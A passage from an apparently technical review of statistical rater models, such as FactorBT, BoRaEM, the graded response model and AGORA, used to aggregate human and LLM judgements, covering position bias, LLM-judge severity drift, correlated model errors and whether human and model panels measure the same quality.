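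Bugakova and colleagues tested this on comparisons of how difficult texts are to read, and added simulated raters who always chose the first text. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy held up as the number of simulated raters rose to equal the number of real ones. It was also the most accurate with no simulated raters, which the researchers take as evidence that the real raters had some position bias.

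They also had raters on a platform owned by Yandex, a Russian search company, compare pages of search results. One dataset paired Google's first page with Yandex's fifth. The pages did not name the search engine, but some raters could recognise it from the design. As the researchers added raters who always chose the left-hand page, only FactorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model ranked Google above Yandex throughout.

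In the second dataset, the researchers made Google's page worse by altering the query, for example from "Tom and Jerry" to "Tom". They then added simulated raters who always chose the left-hand page and others who always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT here, a result that Bugakova and colleagues leave for further study. Every pair set a good Yandex page against a bad Google page, so a rater who always picked Yandex was always right, and no model could distinguish a bias toward Yandex from good judgement. A likely explanation for the result is that Crowd-BT would rate such a person as excellent, while FactorBT could attribute their choices to the page design.

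FactorBT also depends on the analyst to list the irrelevant features. Position is a safe choice because it cannot make a response better. If the analyst adds length, the model will attribute some votes to length even though raters may have cast them because the longer answer was more complete.

### Shift, scale and sign

Even unlimited votes would not fully determine the scores in the multiplied-gap model. Adding a constant to every $r$ leaves the predictions unchanged, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. So does doubling every $r$ and halving every $\beta$, because the predictions depend only on the product $\beta_s(r_i-r_j)$.

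The second of these makes it risky to compare gaps between datasets. If one pool of raters produces gaps twice as large as another's, the responses may differ twice as much or the raters may be twice as discriminating. To tell which, the analyst needs raters or pairs of responses that appear in both datasets. Shejole and colleagues choose one solution by setting the average score to 0 and the root-mean-square score to 1, then adjusting the discriminations to match.

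Reversing the sign of every $r$ and every $\beta$ also leaves the product unchanged, and this matters much more. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0, three raters have a $\beta$ of 1 and a fourth has a $\beta$ of −1. The reversed solution has A at −1 and B at 0, with one good rater and three adversaries. Both solutions give every possible vote the same probability. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry if we reverse the scores and replace each $\eta$ with $1-\eta$. As with label swapping in the Dawid–Skene model, choosing between the solutions requires an assumption from outside the votes, and here that assumption also determines which raters count as adversaries.

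Chen and colleagues suggest starting the fit with $\eta=1$ for everyone, on the assumption that "most annotators are good". If the pool is worse than that, they recommend testing raters on a few gold pairs whose answers experts know. An analyst without experts can, they add, treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters judged it and at least 90 per cent agreed, but this again assumes that the majority is right.

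*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) requires every discrimination parameter to be positive, as do Xie and colleagues. This fixes the parameter's sign, but the model can then represent a rater who reverses the order only as one with almost no discrimination.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, instead require the discriminations to average 1. Unlike majority rule, this gives more weight to decisive raters. If three raters have a $\beta$ of 0.3 and the fourth has −1, the average is −0.025, so the rule would reverse all the signs and side with the fourth rater.

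A negative $\beta$ also does not prove malice. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ratings and found that 28 per cent of raters in one art dataset leaned the opposite way from the population on abstract versus figurative works, but it detected no such reversals for faces.

It is unclear what determined the sign of the fitted $\beta$ values in Shejole and colleagues' experiments. In their main simulation, they drew each rater's $\beta$ at random between −1 and 1, so about half the raters were reversers and nothing in the votes could show which half. Their method still recovered the order of the items well. On real data with known answers, performance was identical whether they started the fit with every $\beta$ at some value or at its negative, and they attribute this to the symmetry. But the symmetry only makes the two solutions equally probable. They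 put the items in opposite orders, so if one is right about 79 per cent of pairs, the other should be right about 21 per cent. Equal performance means that something other than the votes set the direction.

### One list of scores for every rater

Researchers can test the multiplied-gap model's strong claim that raters' log-odds come from a *rank-one matrix*. This matrix has a row for each rater and a column for each response, with entries $\beta_s r_i$. The difference between two entries in a row is that rater's log-odds for the pair. The matrix is rank-one because every row is the same list of scores $r_i$ multiplied by that rater's $\beta_s$.

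For example, if A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, the gap between B and C must be twice the gap between A and B for every rater.

| Rater | A over B | B over C | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, β = 1 | 73% | 88% | 2 |
| Second, β = 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 2 |
| Third | 62% | 88% | 4 |

The first two raters fit the model. The third does not, because the first choice requires a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the second requires a $\beta$ of 1. With 10 raters and 20 responses, the model has to reproduce 190 independent log-odds with 28 free parameters, so a good fit would be informative.

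In comparison data, this condition is the closest equivalent to the claim that quality has one dimension, but it differs from requiring all raters to share one ordering of the responses. The third rater orders A, B and C exactly as the others do and still breaks it, while a rater with a negative $\beta$ satisfies it despite having the opposite ordering. An analyst who wants to claim a single ordering also has to check that the discriminations all have the same sign.

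Yu and colleagues give an example in which the condition fails for a good reason. Three raters compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The first rater, a coding expert, prefers A to B 62 per cent of the time. The other two, both generalists, prefer A to B only 15 per cent of the time. All three prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time. No choice of discriminations can produce this pattern, because the raters agree on the gap between B and C but disagree on whether A is better than B. If the analyst pools the votes, A beats B only 31 per cent of the time, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

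Yu and colleagues therefore add a second part to the rank-one table of shared scores and individual discriminations. This part contains patterns of disagreement that no multiplier can explain. If it is close to zero, one dimension is enough.

Ordinary preference data are badly suited to this test. A log-odds is calculated from a long-run frequency, but a rater usually judges a pair once, so the analyst has to estimate it by pooling many comparisons. With only two responses per prompt, the analyst can still test whether raters agree about which gaps are large, but cannot detect circular preferences, which need at least three responses to the same prompt.

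### Faces with known ages

Shejole and colleagues' method, BoRaEM, fits the multiplied-gap model by expectation–maximisation. Each round updates the scores with the raters' discriminations held fixed, then updates the discriminations with the scores held fixed. A rater's discrimination, $\beta$, rises when the responses they chose have higher scores than those they rejected, and choices between responses with widely separated scores count most.

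The method also assumes in advance that $\beta$ is near 0, which matters for raters with few labels. Suppose a rater makes ten comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and chooses the higher-scoring response eight times. The votes alone would give a $\beta$ of 1.39, but the assumption lowers the estimate to about 0.90.

The paper proves that each update of the scores and discriminations is close to the best possible one when the underlying table is nearly rank one. The proof requires scores between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps every choice probability between 45 and 55 per cent, but the program rescales the scores to a root-mean-square of 1. The evidence that the method works is therefore mostly experimental.

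Shejole and colleagues tested it on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 faces, judging which person in each pair was older. In the second, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of 472 reading passages, judging which was harder to read. The table shows how often each method's scores ordered a pair of faces or passages correctly. HBTL is an earlier method that fits the same formula as BoRaEM.

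| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the faces, BoRaEM removed about 1 per cent of the plain model's errors. Its lead over HBTL was negligible, but it ran in 7 seconds compared with HBTL's 83. On the passages, Crowd-BT did best and removed about 6 per cent of the errors. FactorBT did worse than Crowd-BT, but Bugakova and colleagues found the opposite on data from the same source. Differences this small may therefore depend on implementation details.

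The gain on faces is tiny partly because the people who collected the data had already removed raters who failed gold pairs with large age differences, and a model of discrimination is best at finding those raters. Aczel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with BBQ. On image-compression data from raters who had not passed a screening, BBQ identified the best system in 61 per cent of resampled datasets, compared with 24 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model without rater terms. With screened raters, both were right about 99 per cent of the time. On HUMAINE, a set of more than 100,000 human comparisons of language models, BBQ was right 98.5 per cent of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 97.4 per cent.

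Most of the errors on faces remain whichever model we use. Some must come from people of nearly the same age, and some from chance, since each face took part in only about 55 comparisons. But if someone looks young for their age, most raters will make the same mistake, and modelling the raters separately won't correct it. The scores measure how old people look, which is a real property of the faces and closely related to age, but we could not have learned from the votes alone that it differs from actual age.

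Rater models can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. In simulations with few comparisons and no reversers, the plain Bradley–Terry model was more accurate because the other models had to estimate an extra number for every rater.

Their advantage is much clearer when many raters are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data until they made up 44.4 per cent of all raters. In separate tests, the spammers chose at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers, and a further test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry and BARP became much less accurate.

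This is good evidence that the method can handle careless and hostile raters whose errors are of the kinds it models. But the original raters were always in the majority, so starting every $\beta$ at 0.8 moved the fit toward the correct ranking. If raters who reversed their answers had clearly outnumbered the rest, the same procedure would have ranked the youngest faces as the oldest and labelled the honest raters as adversaries.

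## How is item response theory used when the rater is a language model?

The simplest way to apply item response theory to language models is to treat them as students taking a test. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a model with two numbers for each question:

$$P(m \text{ answers } q \text{ correctly})=\sigma\big(a_q(\theta_m-\delta_q)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of language model $m$, $\delta_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, and $a_q$ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. On a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1.5 succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one with ability 0 succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If every $a_q$ is 1, this is Rasch's original model.

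*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a question's difficulty should depend on both how many models fail it and which ones. Which models fail matters when different models answer different questions. But if every model answers every question, the paper's one-parameter model ranks the questions exactly by failure rate, just as it ranks students by total score.

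Benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of models for calibrating their questions, so the estimates can be much less precise than in school testing (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026). A single ability score per model may also be insufficient. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each question suits each model.

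These methods need an answer key, which open-ended responses don't have. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and treats an answer as correct if the benchmark's prescribed rater rewards it. A stricter rater would make every question on its benchmark look harder, and with only one rater per benchmark, an analyst can't distinguish a strict rater from hard questions. The analyst would need several sets of scores for the same responses and a model of the rater.

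### The graded response model

For raters who give scores, researchers often use the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. (The "response" in its name is the score, not the text being judged.) It gives the probability that a rater's score $Y$ is $k$ or higher:

$$P(Y\ge k)=\sigma(\alpha\theta-\beta_k)$$

Here θ is the latent quality of the text, α is the rater's discrimination and $\beta_k$ is the rater's cut-point for a score of $k$. Unlike the standard many-facet Rasch model, this model lets discrimination vary between raters.

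Suppose two raters use a scale from 1 to 3, and both have cut-points of −1 for a score of 2 and 1 for a score of 3. The first rater has a discrimination of 2, and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. For a response of quality 1, the first rater gives at least a 2 with probability σ(3), or 0.95, and a 3 with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The probability of exactly 2 is the difference, 0.22.

| Quality | Discrimination | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
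|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 2.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 44% | 38% | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 1.32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 1.80 |

Raising both cut-points makes a rater more severe, but severity also depends on $\alpha$, because a rater has an even chance of giving $k$ or more when quality equals $\beta_k/\alpha$. The first rater therefore gives a 3 half the time at a quality of 0.5, while the second does so only at a quality of 2.

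### One rater, four versions of a prompt

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded response model to study how consistent a single LLM rater is. Each rater scored every response four times: with the original prompt, with typos in a few prominent words, with extra line breaks, and with some verbs and adjectives replaced by synonyms. The four prompt versions serve as the test questions. Each has its own discrimination and cut-points, but all four share one θ for each response.

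The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored news summaries, dialogue, answers to users and generated images. Choi and colleagues report two measures for each rater and criterion. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variation in θ that is not estimation error, and they accept values above 0.7. $C_V$ measures how much the variance of θ among responses with the same score differs between the four versions of the prompt. For each version, they calculate this variance at each possible score and average the results. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and they accept values below 0.1.

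No rater met both standards on every criterion. On the news summaries, nine of the 28 combinations of rater and criterion met both. GPT-4o had a $C_V$ of 0.05 or 0.06 and a reliability of at least 0.90 for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but its $C_V$ for coherence was 0.29. On images, every combination failed the $C_V$ standard, with values from 0.16 to 1.32, although reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96.

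$C_V$ is a strange measure of consistency because it shows whether the four versions are equally precise, not whether they agree. If one version lowered every score by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together, so $C_V$ would be zero despite a clear change in severity.

Marginal reliability depends on the scale as well as on the rater. It was lowest, between 0.34 and 0.53, for the yes/no criterion of whether a line of dialogue was understandable. A yes/no score sorts responses into only two groups, so even if it always put them in the correct half of a normal distribution, 36 per cent of the variance in quality would remain within the groups. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, the reliability of the same models rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

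Choi and colleagues derive their equation by assuming that each version of the prompt produces an "internal continuous impression" of the response, equal to θ plus noise. They argue that θ is an intrinsic property of the response rather than an artifact of one instrument, because four differently distorted measurements share it.

This shows at most that θ does not depend on one wording. θ may still depend on the rater, because the same language model reads the response all four times. Its scores alone cannot separate the response's quality from the rater's consistent bias for or against it. For example, a rater that scored answers only by length would be unaffected by typing errors and synonyms in its prompt, so it would look extremely reliable.

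Each rater also gets its own θ for the same response, so seven raters produce seven values, whereas an intrinsic property of the response would have one. In the image results, even reliable raters gave scores that had almost no correlation with people's, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the raters may have been evaluating something else. In this design, θ is best understood as the rater's stable impression of the response, which may well be a common cause of the four scores but is not the response's quality.

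### Five raters and few responses

Pooling different language models can remove biases they don't share. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits the graded response model to several raters at once, with one θ per response and a separate discrimination and set of cut-points for each rater. The method needs no human labels.

Ahn designed AGORA for small evaluation sets, where the Dawid–Skene model has too many parameters to estimate. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene confusion matrices for five raters have 125 entries in total, while AGORA describes the same raters with 25 numbers. With 50 responses, 86 per cent of the matrix entries had fewer than five observations. The Dawid–Skene model also treats the scores as unordered labels, so it does not account for a 4 being closer to a 5 than to a 1.

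In AGORA, a rater's influence is roughly proportional to the square of their discrimination. For a response of average quality, the first rater in the example above would count 16 times as much as the second. A prior pulls the discriminations of uninformative raters towards zero.

Ahn tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models, comparing it with a plain average of the scores, the counterpart of a majority vote on labels. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, first for the full dataset and then for random sets of 50 responses.

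| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | 50 | Dialogue, all 360 | 50 | Translations, all 19,725 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AGORA did best throughout, and its lead over Dawid–Skene grew with fewer responses. But Ahn deliberately chose an uneven pool, which favours a method that weights raters. In 30 random pools of five, again with 50 responses, AGORA's average correlations were 0.518, 0.718 and 0.442, compared with 0.510, 0.715 and 0.442 for simple averaging. AGORA still beat Dawid–Skene in most of these pools, but mainly because Dawid–Skene did worse than simple averaging.

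The method is much more useful when some raters are very bad. When Ahn added up to eight raters that scored at random, the plain average's correlation on the summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene's fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

Across 14 language models, a rater's squared discrimination also correlated with how closely the rater matched people, at 0.65 for summaries, 0.82 for dialogue and 0.66 for translations. This is decent evidence that raters who agreed with other models in these pools also agreed with people. This may not hold elsewhere, because AGORA estimates θ from the models' scores and has no term for errors the models share.

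### Departures from a human score

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use human labels instead of relying on the pool. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that people's judgements depend on a latent preference score and that an LLM rater's score departs from it in a systematic way:

$$Z^{\text{LLM}}=b\,Z^{\text{human}}+\gamma X$$

Here $X$ is a measurable feature of the response, such as length, and γ is how much that feature shifts the LLM's score relative to human scores. In practice there are many features, each with its own γ.

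The LLM's score comes from the probabilities it gives each possible rating, which the researchers either read directly or estimated from 50 repeated judgements. A regression on human labels then finds $b$ and γ. For example, suppose an LLM prefers response B to response A with probability 0.80, so its score is the log-odds, 1.39. If B is one unit longer, with $b$ = 1 and γ = −0.5, the human score is 1.39 + 0.5 = 1.89, and Bridge predicts that 87 per cent of people prefer B.

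Polo and colleagues tested six LLM raters on two datasets. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge consistently predicted people's judgements better than the raw LLM scores did. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the scores, without using any features.

The most surprising result is that all six LLM raters gave length less weight than people did, although LLM raters have a reputation for favouring long answers. The coefficients ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench, where raters score single responses, and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two. Since γ measures only a difference between raters, the LLMs may be weighting length correctly while people overvalue it.

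It's also possible that the LLMs have no length bias. Bridge's equation has no random error, but real LLM scores surely do. Suppose people like long answers because they are more complete, and the LLM measures completeness imprecisely. Length will then help predict people's choices even when we know the LLM's score, and this will appear in the regression as a bias against length. Noisier raters should show a stronger effect. The results fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1 had the smallest length coefficient on both datasets and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had the largest. Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are descriptive associations and that an incorrect model could distort them.

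### Severity and halo in essay marking

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited LLM raters on student essays, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Because every model scored every Portuguese essay, differences in their average scores on those essays already measure severity. The many-facet Rasch model ranked the raters in the same order as the raw averages.

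The models differed greatly in severity. On the Portuguese scale of 0 to 1,000, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet all twelve models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the standard deviation of the models' severities was 8 to 15 times the standard deviation implied by the gap between two trained human raters.

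Severity also changed between versions of the same provider's models:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' marks fall sharply even if their writing stayed the same. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so the changes may be partly due to the serving software. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same when severity changed, which would have made the changes in severity hard to notice.

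A single severity number describes these raters only roughly. Rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the models' severity ranking (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (0.56). On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. Of the remaining two, one showed no such pattern and the other showed the reverse. Correcting each model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays only from 191 points to 160.

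Sunkavalli also measured *halo*, the influence of a rater's overall impression on the scores for separate criteria. It appears as a correlation between criteria that the Rasch model does not explain. The planned comparison, which used different essays for the models and the people, gave average correlations of 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people. In a later check, both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, and the models showed less halo than the people. The models' median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli leaves open whether models show more halo than people. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, which suggests that scores given together should not count as independent measurements.

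An earlier study, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), compared ten models with human experts on two kinds of writing task. It favoured GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their accuracy and weaker rater effects. These results are a poor guide to current models because the later audit found that severity changed so much between versions.

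### Models that make the same mistakes

AGORA's θ, like any latent quality estimated from several raters, relies on conditional independence. Language models may violate this assumption because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training. If several have learned to trust a confident tone, they will overrate the same confident but wrong answers.

A common way to express the cost is the effective number of raters:

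$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $\bar c$ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

To estimate how much of this correlation comes from difficulty, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which left an average correlation of only 0.06. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the original correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Varying the prompts for one model, as Choi and colleagues do, is therefore unlikely to reveal these errors.

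Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors much more independent either. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found the same among stronger models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of comparisons in a benchmark with known answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent raters.

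Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, which make accurate raters look wrong on the same items. If 4 per cent of the labels were wrong and the models' own errors were independent, three models with a measured accuracy of 92 per cent would still have an error correlation above 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly affected their results for ten weaker models, but a few wrong labels mattered much less there because those models made so many errors of their own.

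The cause of the remaining correlation is unclear. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with reinforcement learning to see whether this made their errors more alike, but the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence that preference training isn't the whole explanation, though the largest models may behave differently. Shared training text remains a plausible cause, but neither study tested it directly.

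Shared errors also distort the weights that a latent quality model gives to its raters. Suppose three language models, A, B and C, each have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between any two models' scores would be 0.5. Suppose, however, that A and B both give long answers higher scores, which raises the correlation between them to 0.8 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A model with a single latent quality θ fits these correlations only if A and B each have a correlation of 0.89 with θ and C has a correlation of 0.56. Under AGORA's weighting, A and B would each count almost nine times as much as C, although all three are equally good, and θ would partly reflect length.

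## Do human and model raters recover the same quality?

A latent quality estimated from language models' judgements may reflect only the models' shared errors. Researchers can check this by building a second scale from people's judgements of the same responses. If one property of the responses drives all the judgements, both scales should rank the responses in nearly the same order.

This is a test of *invariance*, the requirement that a scale work the same way whichever raters, criteria or responses an analyst uses. The two scales may have different zero points, because severity is always relative to other raters, but their estimates should correlate. The correlation will be below 1 even if the panels measure the same thing, because each panel's estimates contain some error. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the panels' separation reliabilities, the shares of the variation in their estimates that aren't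 measurement error, the expected correlation is

$$\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

A much lower correlation between the human and model panels is good evidence that they are measuring different things. A high correlation is weaker evidence that both are measuring quality, because language models learn from human writing and often from human preference labels, so they may agree with people because they have picked up the same biases.

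### Two precise scales that disagree

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings of the news summaries in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). *SummEval* has 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts, all of whom had written about summarisation, and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (factual agreement with the article). Cong and colleagues asked 17 open-weight language models for the same scores and fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each panel separately.

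Separation reliability was 0.859 for the human raters and 0.948 for the language models. If both panels measured the same quality, their estimates should correlate at about 0.90, but the actual correlation was 0.37. Correcting for measurement error raises it only to 0.41, so the two scales share about 17 per cent of their variance.

Both reliabilities can be high because each is calculated from one panel's ratings alone. Suppose one panel judges only accuracy, another judges only style, and accuracy and style are uncorrelated across the responses. Each panel can rank the responses precisely, but the two rankings will be unrelated. Separation reliability also counts any error that a whole panel shares as real variation between responses. A value of 0.948 is therefore a reason to expect a similar ranking from more raters of the same kind, but not from a different kind of rater.

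### Crowd workers and small models

An obvious reply is that the panels were poor. The largest of the 17 language models has 14 billion parameters and the smallest 0.8 billion, so none is close to the leading models of 2026. The human panel also mixed experts with crowd workers. Cong and colleagues refitted the model to better panels and got these rank correlations:

| Human panel | Model panel | Correlation in quality |
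|---|---|---|
| All eight people | All 17 models | 0.37 |
| All eight people | Seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 |
| Three experts | Seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.69 |

Dropping the crowd workers helped a great deal, while dropping the small models made little difference. Fabbri and colleagues had already found a correlation close to 0 between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers'. *HaRiM+* (2022), a paper on automatic summary evaluation, plotted the two sets of averages and also found no relation. For example, one summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

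The crowd workers agreed with one another more than chance would predict. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers' scores were so similar across criteria because of halo, the influence of an overall impression. But an overall impression of quality should still correlate with the experts' scores, so the crowd workers apparently agreed on something other than what the experts were judging.

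So the human panel had no single ordering to compare with the models'. In a Rasch model, a summary's estimate depends on its total score, and the panel had three experts and five crowd workers. If the two groups' averages are uncorrelated and equally spread, the total correlates at only 3/√(3² + 5²), or 0.51, with the experts' average. Language models that correlate at 0.69 with the experts and not at all with the crowd would then correlate at 0.35 with the whole panel, which is not far from the 0.41 that Cong and colleagues found. The disagreement between experts and crowd workers was not apparent from the human panel's reliability of 0.859.

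The reply is therefore mostly right, but 0.69 still looks too low for a single shared quality. A standard formula for shortening a panel puts the reliability of seven models at about 0.88. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they rechecked their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores. Some of that rise may be conformity, so the first-round figure is a lower bound. The two rounds' figures imply a reliability between 0.68 and 0.88 for the average of three experts, and so a correlation between 0.77 and 0.88 if experts and models measure the same quality. This rough calculation suggests that experts and mid-sized models differ moderately in what they reward. Larger models might well agree more closely with experts.

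### Residual hardness

Cong and colleagues also asked whether people and models have trouble with the same cases. They define *residual hardness* as the average distance between the scores that a panel gave and the scores that the fitted model expected:

$$H_{id}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left|y_{rid}-\hat y_{rid}\right|$$

Here $y_{rid}$ is rater $r$'s score for summary $i$ on criterion $d$, $\hat y_{rid}$ is the expected score, and $R$ is the number of raters. If three raters have expected scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 but give 5, 2 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, and residual hardness is their mean, 0.87.

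Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, the two panels' residual hardness correlated at only 0.145, or 0.089 by rank. The rank correlation was still 0.092 between the experts and the larger models, although their quality estimates agreed much better. Noise may be part of the reason, since an average of three or eight distances is not very precise.

The differences between criteria are more informative. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median.

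| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The gap for consistency was slightly wider, at 26.2 points between the experts and the larger models. Cong and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to check a summary's claims against the article, while people apply varying standards of coherence.

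However, an item with high residual hardness is not necessarily difficult to rate. For example, a well-written summary might invent its main fact. From its high scores on the other criteria, the model might predict a 4.5 for consistency. If every rater gives it a 1, its residual hardness is 3.5, even though the raters are unanimous and the case is easy. The residual is large because the assumption that one θ explains all four criteria is wrong here.

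Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, residual hardness, can reflect poor statistical fit as well as disagreement between raters. Their check suggests that poor fit matters more for the language models. Residual hardness closely tracked local disagreement among people, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 in absolute value, but the correlations among the models were only 0.37 to 0.62. The highest of the models' correlations was for consistency, so disagreement probably explains part of their trouble with that criterion, but part may also arise because factual accuracy doesn't vary with the other three criteria.

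Developers might still want to send human raters the cases that are easy for people and hard for models. Cong and colleagues tried to predict these cases from features of the text, such as length and the number of digits, but their classifier was too weak to rely on. Given one such case and one other case, it ranked the pair correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

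### A scale that began with a theory

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a more encouraging case. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) first defined what they wanted to measure as eight levels of speech about protected groups. The levels rise from counterspeech, which opposes hate speech, through supportive comments, neutral comments, bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to support for genocide. They chose ten example comments for each level and used ambiguous examples to sharpen the definitions.

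They then wrote ten questions aimed at different parts of this range. The mildest are about a comment's sentiment and whether it is respectful, and the most severe are about whether it calls for violence or mass killing. About 10,000 online workers answered the questions for 50,000 social media comments. Here the comments are the responses, the questions are the criteria, and θ is hatefulness, so a high score is bad.

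Hate speech makes up less than 1 per cent of online comments, so Kennedy and colleagues used an algorithm to select comments across the whole range. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from the set of examples. These shared comments helped link all the raters on one scale.

Most of the written theory's predictions held. The estimated difficulty of the questions rose from −2.62 for sentiment to 0.61 for dehumanisation, 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide, much as the theory implied. But the example comments for hostility scored about the same as those for dehumanisation, and those for violence about the same as those for genocide. The theory also put counterspeech below supportive speech, yet a sample counterspeech comment scored −0.82 and a supportive one −2.99. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which describes the finished dataset,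 lists seven levels, with supportive speech at the bottom.

Part of the scale's good fit comes from selection. Kennedy and colleagues fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality raters and merging more answer options as they went. By Sachdeva and colleagues' count, the screening left 8,472 of 11,143 raters and 39,565 of 50,070 comments. The researchers excluded some raters for working too fast or failing other checks, but excluded others because their answers fitted the model badly.

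### The same order with different distances

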